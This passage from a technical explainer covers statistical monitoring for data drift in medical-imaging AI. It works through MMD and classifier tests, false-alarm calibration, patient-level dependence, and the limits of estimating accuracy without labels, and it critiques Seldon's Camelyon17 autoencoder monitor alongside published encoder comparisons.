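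With 100 test images, guessing gives an accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An accuracy above about 58% is therefore significant at the 0.05 level. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give an approximate formula for the power of the test, which is its chance of detecting a real difference:

power ≈ Φ([ε√n − z/2] / √[1/4 − ε²])

Here n is the number of test images, ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus 50%, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a threshold of 0.05. If the classifier is right 60% of the time, the power is about 64% with 100 test images and 99% with 400.

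The classifier's accuracy is easier to interpret than MMD², and it can also rank the new images by how unusual they are, so that a radiologist can look at the most unusual ones. But training the classifier leaves fewer images for testing, which is why *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers classifier tests unsuitable for small datasets. Continuous monitoring also requires a new classifier for every batch, so Roschewitz and colleagues reject the method as impractical.

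### From one test to a continuous stream

A hospital that tests each day's images at a threshold of 0.05 should expect a false alarm about every 20 days, even if nothing ever changes. If the daily tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79% within 30 days and nearly 100% within a year. A stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but can't eliminate them, so a hospital has to decide how many it will tolerate.

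*Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) expresses this decision as an expected run time (ERT), the average number of images before a false alarm when nothing has changed. If every new image has the same probability α of causing a false alarm, then ERT = 1/α. For an ERT of 5,000 images, α is 0.0002, and a hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day would have a false alarm every 50 days on average. Single runs vary a lot around this average, and about 63% would have a false alarm within the first 5,000 images.

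To detect changes quickly, a monitor can test the latest W images each time a new one arrives. With a window of 100, consecutive tests share 99 images, so if one window stays below the threshold, the next probably will too. A threshold that gives the correct false-alarm rate for the first window is therefore too strict for later ones. False alarms become rarer than intended, by an unknown amount, and the monitor takes longer to detect real changes.

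Cobb and colleagues solve this by letting the threshold vary over the first W tests. They find the thresholds by simulation, using only the N reference images:

1. The software picks 2W − 1 reference images at random and treats them as a short artificial stream. The other images remain as the reference.
2. It slides a window of W images along the stream, one image at a time, and computes the distance at each of the W positions.
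3. It repeats this thousands of times with new random picks. Nothing has changed in any of these streams, so any alarm would be false.
4. For the first position, it chooses the threshold that a share α of the streams exceed.
5. It drops those streams, chooses the second threshold so that a share α of the remaining ones exceed it, and continues to the last position.

Dropping streams accounts for the overlap, because each threshold then applies only to windows that follow a series of tests without an alarm. After W tests, the threshold stays constant, since every later window has the same kind of history. Keeping the artificial stream separate from the reference prevents the same image from appearing in both, which would make the two sets look too similar and the thresholds too low.

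Cobb and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 1,000 reference points, a window of 25 and target run times between 128 and 1,024. For each setting, they measured the average run time over 50,000 unchanged streams. Two earlier detectors missed their targets by 19% to 25% on average, compared with about 1% for the new method. On the same data, one of the earlier detectors ran about 30% too long with a target of 128 and about 30% too short with a target of 1,024, so a fixed correction factor would not have helped. When set to the same run time, the new MMD detector and the earlier one reacted equally fast to real changes, so the accurate calibration did not make the MMD detector less sensitive.

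For accurate calibration, Seldon recommends a reference set about ten times as large as the expected run time, or some 50,000 images for an expected run time of 5,000. Its manual page for this detector, *Online Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, also recommends running at least ten times as many simulations as the expected run time.

The expected run time also holds only for independent images from the same distribution as the reference set. A new hospital almost never supplies such images, because its scanners and patients differ at least slightly from those of the original hospitals. The figure therefore describes how often the monitor would raise an alarm at a hospital identical to the original ones. It doesn't give the probability that a particular alarm at the real hospital is false.

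### Window size and detection delay

A small window responds quickly to a severe change because new images soon fill it, but a large window is better at detecting a slight change because random variation averages out. As a simplified example, suppose a new scanner setting raises the average of a single feature by 0.2, and the feature has a standard deviation of 1. The average of 25 images typically varies by 0.2 from chance alone, so the change is no larger than the noise. The average of 400 images varies by only 0.05, so the change is four times the noise. But a hospital that takes 40 X-rays a day needs ten days to collect 400 images. If the setting had distorted every image badly, a 25-image window could have raised the alarm on the first day.

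A hospital that wants a longer expected run time between false alarms needs a higher threshold, but the distance then takes longer to cross it after a real change.

### Several images from one patient

The tests described so far assume that images are drawn independently. Gretton and colleagues state this assumption for MMD, and Cobb and colleagues for the stream. Many examinations violate it. For example, a standard mammography exam produces four images, two of each breast, which share the woman's breast density, the scanner and often the technician.

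In the four-image example, suppose 0 and 1 come from two images of one woman, and 2 and 3 from two images of another. The MMD² is still 0.77, but it may reflect only a difference between the two women. Grouping 0 with 2 or with 3 splits up each woman's images, which could never happen in practice because they arrive together. If the test keeps each woman's images together, the only possible shuffle swaps the two women. This leaves MMD² at 0.77, so the p-value is 1 and the data contain no evidence that the hospitals differ.

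With more patients, the error is less obvious. Shuffling single images spreads each patient over both groups, which makes the groups more alike than two real groups of patients would be. The real distance then looks unusually large, and the test raises too many false alarms. *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind*, a paper on clinical trials, states that a valid permutation test requires the data to have the same distribution under every assignment of labels that the shuffling allows. Assignments that split a patient's images between groups violate this condition.

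A genetics experiment shows how large the effect can be. *Mutational sources of trans-regulatory variation affecting gene expression in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports growing the same yeast strain at 146 positions on plates, with four populations at each position, and comparing each group of four with all the other populations. Since the strain was the same everywhere, about 5% of the p-values should have been below 0.05, but 25.3% were with Student's t-test and 13.7% with a rank-based test. Populations at the same position resembled each other, much as images of the same patient do. The researchers switched to a permutation test that accounted for both levels of the data, the positions and the populations within them.

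Roschewitz and colleagues apply the same remedy to mammograms. They keep one exam per patient, accept only exams with exactly four images, and keep each exam's images together when they draw samples or shuffle labels for the MMD test. The test therefore treats a window of 250 exams (1,000 images) as 250 units. On test sets drawn without any shift, the false-alarm rate of the feature-based tests stayed near the expected 5%.

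The rate was a little higher on mammograms for their output-based test, which applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the model's predictions. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to the very uneven sizes of the four breast-density classes. Another possible cause is that a standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test treats the four images of an exam as independent.

Shuffling whole exams does not remove every dependence, because exams from the same day may share a technician or a scanner fault, and tissue patches from the same slide share a stain. A monitor for a stream also needs to account for dependence between images, for example by averaging each exam's feature vectors and counting the exam as one observation.

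### Two hospitals with misleading alarms

Badea and colleagues distinguish between changed images and worse diagnoses, and this distinction applies even to a perfectly calibrated test. An example with two hypothetical hospitals illustrates this. At the original hospital, 100 of every 1,000 X-rays show a dense shadow, 50 show a faint one and 850 show none. Doctors there count both kinds of shadow as pneumonia. The model flags every dense shadow and 40 of the 50 faint ones, so it makes 10 errors per 1,000 X-rays. The overall brightness of the image does not affect the model.

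| | Original hospital | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Normal | 20% higher | Normal |
| Dense, faint and no shadow | 100, 50, 850 | 100, 50, 850 | 100, 50, 850 |
| Shadows that count as pneumonia | Dense and faint | Dense and faint | Dense only |
| Errors per 1,000 X-rays | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Feature-based alarm | Only by chance | Yes | Only by chance |

Hospital A's scanner produces brighter images, which set off the alarm without causing the model to make more errors. A larger test window would only make the alarm more certain to go off. With enough images, a good test will detect even a trivial difference, so a very small p-value does not imply great harm.

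Hospital B has a pure concept shift. The mix of images is unchanged, but its doctors count only dense shadows as pneumonia. The model is now right to leave 10 faint shadows unflagged, but the 40 it flags are false positives. Errors rise from 10 to 40, and a test on unlabelled images would not detect the increase however many images it used.

*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) makes the same point about a learner with labelled data from one place and unlabelled data from another. In its example, the two places differ only in how inputs map to labels, and the learner cannot tell from any amount of such data which of two features to use in the new place.

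### The same images with two different error rates

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this limit. They assume perfect knowledge of the images and labels at the original hospitals and of the images at the new one. Even then, if the model could be any classifier, its accuracy at the new hospital can be determined only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible probability of disease for each image. This is because the model's expected error is the average probability that its answer is wrong across the new images. Its answers can be computed from the images alone, but those probabilities cannot.

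So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues give an example where the same images could come from either a covariate shift or a prevalence shift. They use two overlapping bell curves, but simple counts show the same thing.

Suppose that at the original hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of the diseased patients and 20% of the healthy ones, and the model flags every X-ray with a shadow. Then 320 of the 1,000 X-rays show a shadow, and the model makes 200 errors. At the new hospital, 500 of 1,000 X-rays show a shadow.

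| | Original hospital | New hospital under covariate shift | New hospital under prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, diseased | 160 | 250 | 400 |
| Shadow, healthy (false positive) | 160 | 250 | 100 |
| No shadow, diseased (missed case) | 40 | 29 | 100 |
| No shadow, healthy | 640 | 471 | 400 |
| Total errors | 200 | 279 | 200 |

Under covariate shift, the probability of disease given an image stays the same, so half of the patients with shadows are still diseased, and the error rate rises from 20% to about 28%. Under prevalence shift, diseased and healthy patients each look the same as before. There can then be 500 shadows only if half of all patients are diseased, and the error rate stays at 20%. The unlabelled X-rays are identical in both cases. Without any assumption, the error rate could be anything from 0% (if every patient with a shadow were diseased and every patient with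 a clear image were healthy) to 100% (if the reverse were true).

More detailed features can sometimes rule out a pure prevalence shift. If only prevalence has changed, the new images must be a mixture of the old diseased and healthy images in different proportions. Roschewitz and colleagues use this idea to identify the type of shift. Their software estimates the new prevalence, resamples the reference set to match it, and runs the MMD test again. If a difference remains, prevalence alone can't explain the change; otherwise, they attribute the change to prevalence. That attribution is plausible but not proven, because the new images in Garg and colleagues' example also fit such a mixture, and the cause could still be a covariate shift.

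### Assumptions that allow an estimate

If a hospital assumes covariate shift, it can estimate the model's error by reweighting the labelled validation images from the original hospitals. Each image gets the weight p_new(x)/p_ref(x), the ratio of how common that kind of image is at the new hospital to how common it is at the original ones. In the example, images with shadows have a weight of 0.50/0.32, or about 1.56, and clear images have a weight of 0.50/0.68, or about 0.74. The 160 false positives then count as 250 and the 40 missed cases as 29, which gives the 279 errors in the table.

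This works only if every kind of image at the new hospital also occurs in the validation data. A new scanner often breaks this condition. If its images have a texture that no validation image has, there are no labelled examples to weight, so the estimate does not cover those images.

Under prevalence shift, the weights depend on the diagnosis instead of the image. The hospital first needs the new prevalence, which it can work out from the share of images that the model flags:

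prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. The formula fails if the model flags diseased and healthy patients equally often. *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) applies the same principle to more than two classes, in this case causes of death. It assumes that people who die of a given cause have similar symptoms in hospitals and in the community, even though the causes differ in frequency between the two settings.

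Other methods allow more complicated shifts but need other restrictions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the prevalence to change together with a few features, and proves that the data can then determine the shift. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) allows the distribution of images in every class to change by a common factor that depends on the image. It shows that the new distribution can be recovered if the factor belongs to a restricted family, every class still occurs at the new site, and no class looks like a combination of the others. For a model that only separates diseased from healthy patients, the last condition means that the two groups must not look the same.

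Garg and colleagues also propose average thresholded confidence, a method that estimates a model's error rate from its confidence. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of its labelled validation images. The method finds the confidence level that 10% of those images fall below, for example 0.7. If 18% of the images at the new hospital fall below 0.7, the method estimates an 18% error rate there. In tests on several image and text benchmarks, including WILDS, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

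The method assumes that the share of images below the same confidence level still matches the model's error rate at the new hospital. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail for some shifts. It fails at Hospital B because the model's confidence there has the same distribution as before, so the method would still estimate 10 errors per 1,000 X-rays when the real number is 40.

The images alone can't confirm any of these assumptions, so a hospital needs at least some labels to check them. If experts label 200 randomly chosen X-rays and find that the model is wrong on 20, the error rate is about 10%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. But if only 2% of patients have the disease, the sample contains about four diseased patients, far too few to measure how many cases the model misses.

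## A benchmark demonstration: an autoencoder monitor meets a new hospital

Alibi Detect, an open-source Python library, includes a worked example of a complete monitor running on real tissue images. Seldon, the company behind the library, trains an autoencoder on Camelyon17 patches and connects it to the MMD detector of Cobb and colleagues. The code then counts how many patches arrive before an alarm, first at the original hospitals and then at a new one. The older documentation still shows the output of a run from August 2021.

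The new hospital is the fifth Camelyon17 hospital, where Koh and colleagues' baseline network scored 70.3%, compared with 93.2% at the three training hospitals.

### From 27,648 numbers to 32

Each patch has 96 by 96 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 27,648 numbers in total. Seldon draws 2,000 patches at random from the training hospitals, trains the autoencoder on 1,000 of them and keeps the other 1,000 as the reference set.

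The encoder has five convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters across its input and records how well each filter matches at each position. Each layer has more filters than the one before but applies them at fewer positions, so the patch shrinks from 27,648 numbers to 8,192, then 3,072, 1,024, 320 and finally the 32 that form the feature vector. The decoder reverses these steps to rebuild the patch.

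Training runs for five epochs, or passes through the 1,000 patches. The software takes 32 patches at a time and adjusts both networks to reduce the mean squared difference between the original colour values and the rebuilt ones. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, this error fell from 0.0797 in the first epoch to 0.0164 in the fifth. The square root of 0.0164 is about 0.13, so a typical rebuilt value was wrong by about 13% of the full range. The error was still falling when training stopped after only 160 adjustments.

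It's hard to tell from this error how much tissue structure the 32 numbers retain, because Seldon doesn't report the error a decoder could achieve using just the average colour of each patch. But a monitor only needs an encoder that gives patches from different hospitals different vectors, and a rough encoder may do that well enough even if the reconstructions are poor.

### Why the autoencoder needs its own patches

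If the same 1,000 patches had been used both to train the autoencoder and as the reference set, the autoencoder might have overfitted them and made any new patches look different. Calibration would not correct this, because the detector sets its thresholds from simulations that compare reference patches only with each other, and the autoencoder would already have seen all of them. The simulated distances would be too small and the thresholds too low, so the monitor would raise more false alarms than its setting implies.

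Five short epochs probably allowed little memorising, but longer training increases the risk. In a larger experiment on the same dataset, Cobb and colleagues trained for 25 epochs on 10,000 patches and also kept those patches out of the reference set. An example for Frouros, another open-source library, splits its images three ways, with 40,000 for the classifier, 19,000 for the autoencoder and 1,000 for the reference set.

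### Setting the alarm

The expected run time is 150 patches, so each new patch should have a 1 in 150 chance of causing a false alarm. The test window holds 20 patches. In the procedure that Cobb and colleagues describe, the detector fills the window with reference patches before the first new patch arrives, and each new patch then replaces the oldest one. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm after five new patches, when 15 of the 20 in the window still come from the original hospitals.

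The code contains a small mistake: it defines 50,000 as the number of simulations for setting the thresholds but never passes this number to the detector. The detector therefore used its default of 1,000, which is listed in Seldon's technical reference page, *alibi_detect.cd.mmd_online*. The library recommends ten times the expected run time, which here means at least 1,500 simulations. With 1,000 simulations and a false-alarm probability of 1 in 150, only six or seven simulated streams lie above each threshold, so chance strongly affects where the threshold falls. With 50,000 simulations, about 300 streams would have been above it. The current version of Seldon's documentation still has the same mistake.

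### Fifteen runs at each place

Seldon ran the monitor 15 times on patches from the original hospitals, where every alarm is false, and 15 times on patches from the new hospital.

| Patches until the alarm | Average | Median | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospitals | 155.6 | 122 | 28 | 575 |
| New hospital | 12.7 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Every alarm at the new hospital came sooner than any of the false alarms. A calibrated monitor would raise a false alarm within 20 patches in about one run in eight, so one alarm that early would be weak evidence of a difference between the hospitals. But 15 in a row are practically impossible by chance, so the monitor clearly detected a difference.

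The evidence for the false-alarm rate is weaker. The average of 155.6 patches is close to the target of 150, but run times vary so much that an average of 15 runs typically misses the true value by about 39 patches. If the run times follow the distribution that the method aims for, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 100 to 280 patches. All 15 runs also used the same autoencoder and thresholds, so they can't show how the result would vary if an engineer set up the monitor again.

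In their larger experiment, Cobb and colleagues set up the detector 150 times, each time with a newly trained autoencoder, and recorded 100 run times per set-up. They used a reference set of 10,000 patches and a window of 100 patches, and set the target for the average run time without a change at 5,000 patches. The measured average was 4,949, 1% below the target. When the patches came from the new hospital, the detector took an average of 52.8 patches to flag the change.

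Even this experiment involves few patients. Its 15,000 runs without a change used about 74 million patches in total, but the entire WILDS version of Camelyon17 has only 455,954, so the runs must have reused patches many times, all from the same 30 slides.

### False alarms per day

A hospital can convert the expected run time into a false-alarm rate with a simple division:

false alarms per day = images per day / expected run time

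At 200 images a day, an expected run time of 150 images gives about 1.3 false alarms a day, and someone would have to investigate each one. Seldon presumably chose such a low value so that the example would finish quickly, but staff at a hospital that copied it would soon start to ignore the alarms.

For one false alarm in 90 days on average, the same hospital needs an expected run time of 90 × 200 = 18,000.

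| Expected run time | Time between false alarms at 200 images a day | Average delay at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 18 hours | 12.7 patches (about 1.5 hours) |
| 5,000 | 25 days | 52.8 patches (about 6 hours) |
| 18,000 | 90 days | Not reported |

The first two rows come from the two experiments, and the times assume that images arrive evenly around the clock. The expected run time is 33 times as long in the second row as in the first, but the delay is only about four times as long, although the window size also changed. For a difference this obvious, a hospital can probably keep false alarms rare and still detect it within a day. A subtler difference would take longer to detect, but neither experiment measures how much longer.

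An expected run time of 18,000 also requires more preparation. Under Seldon's tenfold rules, it would need 180,000 simulations and 180,000 reference images, which is 900 days of images at this hospital.

A monitor that averages one false alarm every 90 days can also raise one sooner. For a 90% chance of no false alarm in 90 days, the hospital would need an expected run time of about 171,000 images.

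For tissue slides, the hospital also has to decide what counts as an image. Seldon counts patches, and a slide from the training hospitals supplies about 11,000 on average. If a laboratory sent every patch through the monitor with an expected run time of 150, it should expect about 75 false alarms per slide, even if the patches were independent. An expected run time of 18,000 patches would cover fewer than two slides. The laboratory could count each slide as one observation, but Camelyon17's 30 training slides would be far too few for a reference set.

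### New patches from old slides

The runs without a change draw their patches from the same training data as the autoencoder and the reference set. The code also defines a stream of held-out validation patches from the same hospitals but never uses it.

The monitor never received a patch that the autoencoder had trained on or that was in the reference set, because the training stream goes through its 302,436 patches in random order before repeating any, and the demonstration used fewer than 5,000. Using the held-out stream would probably have changed little, because Koh and colleagues took its patches from the same 30 slides as the training patches.

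Neither stream includes a new slide. Patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scan, while a new slide from the same hospital may be a little darker or contain a different kind of tissue. The average of 155.6 measures how long the monitor runs on new patches from old slides, but a laboratory needs to know how long the monitor would run on slides from new patients. Testing this would require more slides from the training hospitals, none of them used for the autoencoder's patches or the reference set.

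The order of the patches also makes the test easier. The demonstration uses the standard WILDS data loader, which shuffles the images, according to WILDS's *get started* guide. If every slide supplied equally many patches, a window of 20 would contain patches from about 15 different slides and so resemble the reference set, which mixes all 30. In a laboratory that processes one slide after another, all 20 patches would usually come from a single slide. The monitor would then compare one patient's slide with a mixture of 30 slides, and it would probably raise an alarm much sooner than after 150 patches, even if nothing had changed.

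Half the patches in each stream contain tumour, so differences in prevalence don't affect the comparison. In a working laboratory, the share of tumour patches is typically much lower. If the laboratory used this reference set, that difference could set off the alarm even at one of the original hospitals.

### A complete and sudden change

In the 15 runs at the new hospital, every new patch comes from that hospital, as it would if the hospital had just installed the model. But such a hospital already knows that its images come from a different place than the reference images, so it learns little from an alarm on the first morning. To detect later changes, it would need a new reference set of its own images, collected while someone confirmed that the model was working.

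The demonstration doesn't include partial or gradual changes, so it is less relevant to a hospital where only some images change, for example because one of its five scanners gets new software. If a share s of the images comes from a new distribution and the rest from the old one, the true squared MMD is s² times what it would be if all images had changed. With one scanner in five, it is 0.2², or 4%, of the full value, and only about four patches in a window of 20 would come from the altered scanner.

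The new hospital is also easy to recognise. Cobb and colleagues describe its images as "subtly different", but Koh and colleagues chose it for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. Running the monitor on images from the fourth hospital as well would probably have been a harder test, and would have required changing one word in the code.

### Would average colour work as well?

Images from these hospitals differ largely in colour, since staining is the main source of variation in the dataset. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) plots the colours of tumour and healthy patches from the three training hospitals and finds that a network can use average colour to help distinguish them. It also notes that the hospitals see different mixes of cancer stages, which affects the shape of the cells. An alarm at the new hospital could therefore reflect differences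 in the stain, the scanner, the patients or all three.

Seldon's demonstration doesn't test two simpler alternatives to the trained autoencoder. The first would replace the 32 features with three numbers, the average red, green and blue of each patch, and leave the rest of the monitor unchanged. If this version also raised an alarm after about 13 patches, the autoencoder would have added nothing on this test. The second is an encoder with random, untrained weights, which the library also offers. Testing it would show whether the 160 training adjustments made any difference. The next section covers experiments that compare encoders.

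### No diagnoses

The demonstration has no diagnostic model to predict whether a patch contains tumour, so it can't be used to count misdiagnoses or to show that an alarm would have prevented any. Seldon quotes the accuracy figures of Koh and colleagues to explain why a hospital would want a monitor.

*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) comes closer. It describes training a tumour classifier on a mix of Camelyon17 hospitals, measuring its accuracy at each one, and testing whether a monitor detects when all the images start coming from a single hospital. Accuracy differed between hospitals, which is a reason to use such a monitor. Tests trained directly on the images detected the change more reliably than a test that relied on the tumour classifier.

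The alarm in Seldon's demonstration doesn't depend on the diagnostic model. A hospital would get the alarm after about 13 patches whether it used the baseline network, which gets about 30% of the new hospital's patches wrong, or the self-supervised network, which gets fewer than 5% wrong.

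## Controlled comparisons: what autoencoder features miss

Seldon's autoencoder detected a hospital with distinctive colours after about 13 patches. Whether it would detect a subtler change depends on what its 32 features retain from each patch. In controlled experiments, researchers have taken archived images, introduced a known change and counted how often different monitors detect it. The results depend heavily on the encoder and the kind of shift.

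### What squared error keeps

Since training minimises the mean squared error and leaves room for only 32 numbers, it favours features that describe many pixels at once.

A Camelyon17 patch has 96 × 96 = 9,216 pixels, and a 10 × 10-pixel lesion covers about 1% of them. Suppose patches typically differ in overall brightness by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lesion is 0.3 darker than the tissue around it. An autoencoder that ignores overall brightness is wrong by about 0.1 at every pixel, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the mean squared error. An autoencoder that replaces the lesion with ordinary tissue is wrong by 0.3 at 1% of the pixels, which adds only 0.3² × 0.01 ≈ 0.001.

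Brightness therefore counts ten times as much as the lesion, even though the lesion stands out three times as strongly. If only one patch in ten contains a lesion, brightness counts a hundred times as much over the whole training set. Seldon's autoencoder finished training with an error of 0.0164, so leaving out this lesion entirely would account for only about 6% of the error on its patch.

However, a small autoencoder may well retain signs of a disease that changes the whole image. A tumour that fills the patch and darkens its average colour, for example, affects thousands of pixels.

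### The link to principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older way to shorten a list of numbers. The first component is the direction along which the images vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

PCA is closely related to the simplest kind of autoencoder, a linear one, in which each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values and each rebuilt pixel is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the autoencoder has k features and that an engineer has subtracted the average image from every image. Every image it can rebuild is then a mixture of k fixed patterns. For any choice of patterns, the best reconstruction is the mixture closest to the original, and its average error is

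average squared error = total variance − variance captured by the k patterns.

The first k principal components capture the most variance of any k patterns, so they give the lowest error. The features of a fully trained linear autoencoder may be mixtures of these components, but they contain the same information.

A change outside the patterns an autoencoder retains does not affect its features. Suppose each image consists of two independent numbers: brightness, with a standard deviation of 10, and graininess, with a standard deviation of 1. A linear autoencoder with one feature keeps the brightness and replaces every image's graininess with the average.

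| Change at the new hospital | Effect on the feature | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 |
| Brightness rises by 10 | Rises by one standard deviation | 1 |
| Graininess rises by 3 | None | 10 |
| Graininess varies half as much | None | 0.25 |

In the third row, the images have changed by three standard deviations, but an MMD test on the feature would raise an alarm only by chance, no matter how many images it used.

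Seldon's autoencoder is not linear, so this result does not apply to it exactly. A non-linear network can summarise curved patterns of variation, and an unfamiliar kind of image may affect its features in unpredictable ways. But its training also minimises squared error, and small details still contribute little to that error.

### Reconstruction error as a second signal

The table also suggests monitoring the reconstruction error as well as the features. The error increases when graininess rises, even though the feature doesn't change, but it doesn't respond to the change in brightness that the feature detects.

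According to Guan and colleagues, Bóbeda and colleagues used convolutional autoencoders to look for drift in mammography data in *Unsupervised data drift detection using convolutional autoencoders* (2023), analysing both the reconstruction error and changes in the feature vectors. Guan and colleagues give no detection rates, so the example shows how to build such a monitor but doesn't show how well it works.

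A monitor that raises an alarm only when reconstruction error increases would miss the shift in the last row of the table, where the error falls. A scanner that produces blurrier images could lower the error because smooth images are easier to reconstruct. The error is also averaged over all pixels, so a small lesion has little effect on it, just as it has little effect on training. Guan and colleagues warn that autoencoder monitors are sensitive to network design, training quality and noise in the data, and may miss shifts that the reconstruction task does not capture well.

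Reconstruction error may be more useful for checking single images. Dombrowski and colleagues mention it as a way to detect an out-of-distribution input.

### Training images and the number of features

A linear autoencoder trained on 1,000 patches can rebuild only mixtures of those patches. If none of them contains a tissue fold, the autoencoder cannot rebuild a fold properly, and its features capture only the parts of the fold that resemble patterns it has retained. Seldon's 1,000 training patches also come from only 30 slides, so they include few examples of how patients and stains vary. *CheXstray* (2022), a drift monitor for chest X-rays, uses a broader training set, which consists of frontal and side views from the training images of PadChest, a large Spanish collection. Its variational autoencoder describes each feature by a range of values instead of a single number.

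Using more features retains more detail but can make the statistical test less sensitive. Suppose the features are independent, each has a standard deviation of 1, and a new scanner raises one of them by 1. With 32 features, the average squared distance between two images from the original hospitals is 64, and between an old image and a new one it is 65. With 512 features, as in the autoencoder that Kore and colleagues used, the two averages are 1,024 and 1,025. The difference is still 1 but is much harder to detect against the variation in the other 511 features. Testing each feature separately with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also becomes less sensitive, because the Bonferroni threshold falls from about 0.0016 with 32 features to about 0.0001 with 512.

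The right number of features therefore depends on the change, which nobody knows in advance. If the change affects many features at once, a longer vector may even help.

### Digits and small photographs

Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of reducing images to fewer numbers, and much of the later medical work builds on their design. They used handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour photographs of objects and animals from CIFAR-10. They altered the test images in ten ways, including random noise at three strengths, combined rotation, shifting and zooming at three strengths, and the removal of some images of one class. One alteration was adversarial, using tiny pixel changes computed to make a classifier fail. They applied the alterations to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images and repeated each test on five random splits of the data.

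The comparison included a trained autoencoder with 32 features, the same autoencoder with random weights, 32 principal components, the raw pixels, and the output probabilities of an image classifier. The table gives the share of shifts that each one detected, averaged over all the alterations.

| What the test compares | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 1,000 images | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 10,000 images |
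|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 28% | 55% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | 38% | 55% | 54% | 63% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | 56% | 77% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 59% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifier outputs | 35% | 50% | 70% | 79% |

The rates are low partly because some of the alterations are almost undetectable. With the weakest noise and 1,000 images, for example, MMD on the untrained autoencoder detected 7% of shifts, barely more than the 5% expected from false alarms.

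Training the autoencoder did not help. The untrained version scored as high as the trained one or higher in all four columns. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since there were only five random splits. An untrained encoder might therefore have worked about as well in Seldon's demonstration.

The results for 10,000 images, in the last column, fit the argument about discarded detail. A sample that large reduces the effect of chance variation, so the detail that the features leave out matters more. The principal components retained about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10, but they and the trained autoencoder both detected fewer shifts than the raw pixels did.

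Rabanser and colleagues got the highest overall detection rate by comparing classifier outputs one class at a time with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. The gap was clearest on adversarial images, which differ little from the originals in their pixels but have a large effect on a classifier. With 1,000 images, tests on the outputs detected 83% of these shifts, compared with 40% for MMD on the untrained autoencoder. The untrained autoencoder was better at detecting strong noise with only 10 images, succeeding in 50% of tests compared with 17% for the outputs.

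Rabanser and colleagues also found a shift they had not created. Their tests indicated that MNIST's official training and test sets differ, although researchers generally treat them as random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A check with labels suggested that the difference was harmless. The next section covers Badea and colleagues' study of the difference between detectable and harmful shifts in chest X-rays.

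A digit or an animal fills most of its image, so rotating it affects both the pixels and the classifier. A small nodule on a chest X-ray takes up very little of the image, so the ranking of methods may be different for medical scans.

### Retinal photographs from many hospitals

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, ran a similar comparison on 130,486 photographs of the retina from 31,805 patients. The photographs came from a multi-hospital screening programme in California for diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes. The researchers trained a model to grade the disease and then simulated shifts by restricting the new images to one group, such as women or patients with other eye conditions. These shifts changed only the mix of patients or image qualities, so no single image was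 unusual.

The model's diagnostic performance differed across these groups. Its sensitivity for disease that needs a referral ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. Its accuracy over five grades was 89% on images of excellent quality and 84% on those of adequate quality.

Koch and colleagues tested three monitors. The first compared the grading model's outputs on old and new images. The second trained a classifier to tell old images from new ones. The third used MMD with a kernel trained for each comparison instead of a fixed encoder. Because the kernel compares every image with every other, it uses a lot of memory, so they reduced the images for this monitor from 512 by 512 pixels to 96 by 96. They also tested the classifier on the smaller images to check whether image size explained the MMD results. The table gives detection rates with 1,000 images for training and 500 for the test.

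| Shift | MMD, 96 pixels | Classifier, 96 pixels | Classifier, 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with other conditions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ethnicity | 100% | 89% | 93% |
| Only images of adequate quality | 42% | 98% | 100% |
| Only women | 18% | 7% | 4% |

MMD did poorly on image-quality shifts. Resolution wasn't the main reason, since the classifier detected 98% of these shifts at the same image size. On the other three shifts, MMD did at least as well as the classifier with 500 test images, but it fell behind with fewer images. With 100 images, it detected 40% of the shifts to patients with other conditions, while the output-based test still detected all of them. Koch and colleagues suggest the output-based test works well here because other eye conditions plausibly affect the model's predictions.

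Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. Only the classifier detected the shift to female patients, and it needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79%. A clinic that takes 100 photographs a day would need 300 days to collect that many.

The size of the network also made a large difference. When Koch and colleagues replaced the classifier's 50-layer network with a shallow one with four convolutional layers, the detection rate for the shift in image quality fell from 100% to 18% with 500 test images, even though they had trained the small network specifically to tell the two groups apart. Seldon's encoder is similarly shallow, with five convolutional layers, and it is not trained to tell hospitals apart. This suggests that it could miss a change in image quality, though Koch and colleagues did not test an autoencoder.

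### Five encoders on three kinds of image

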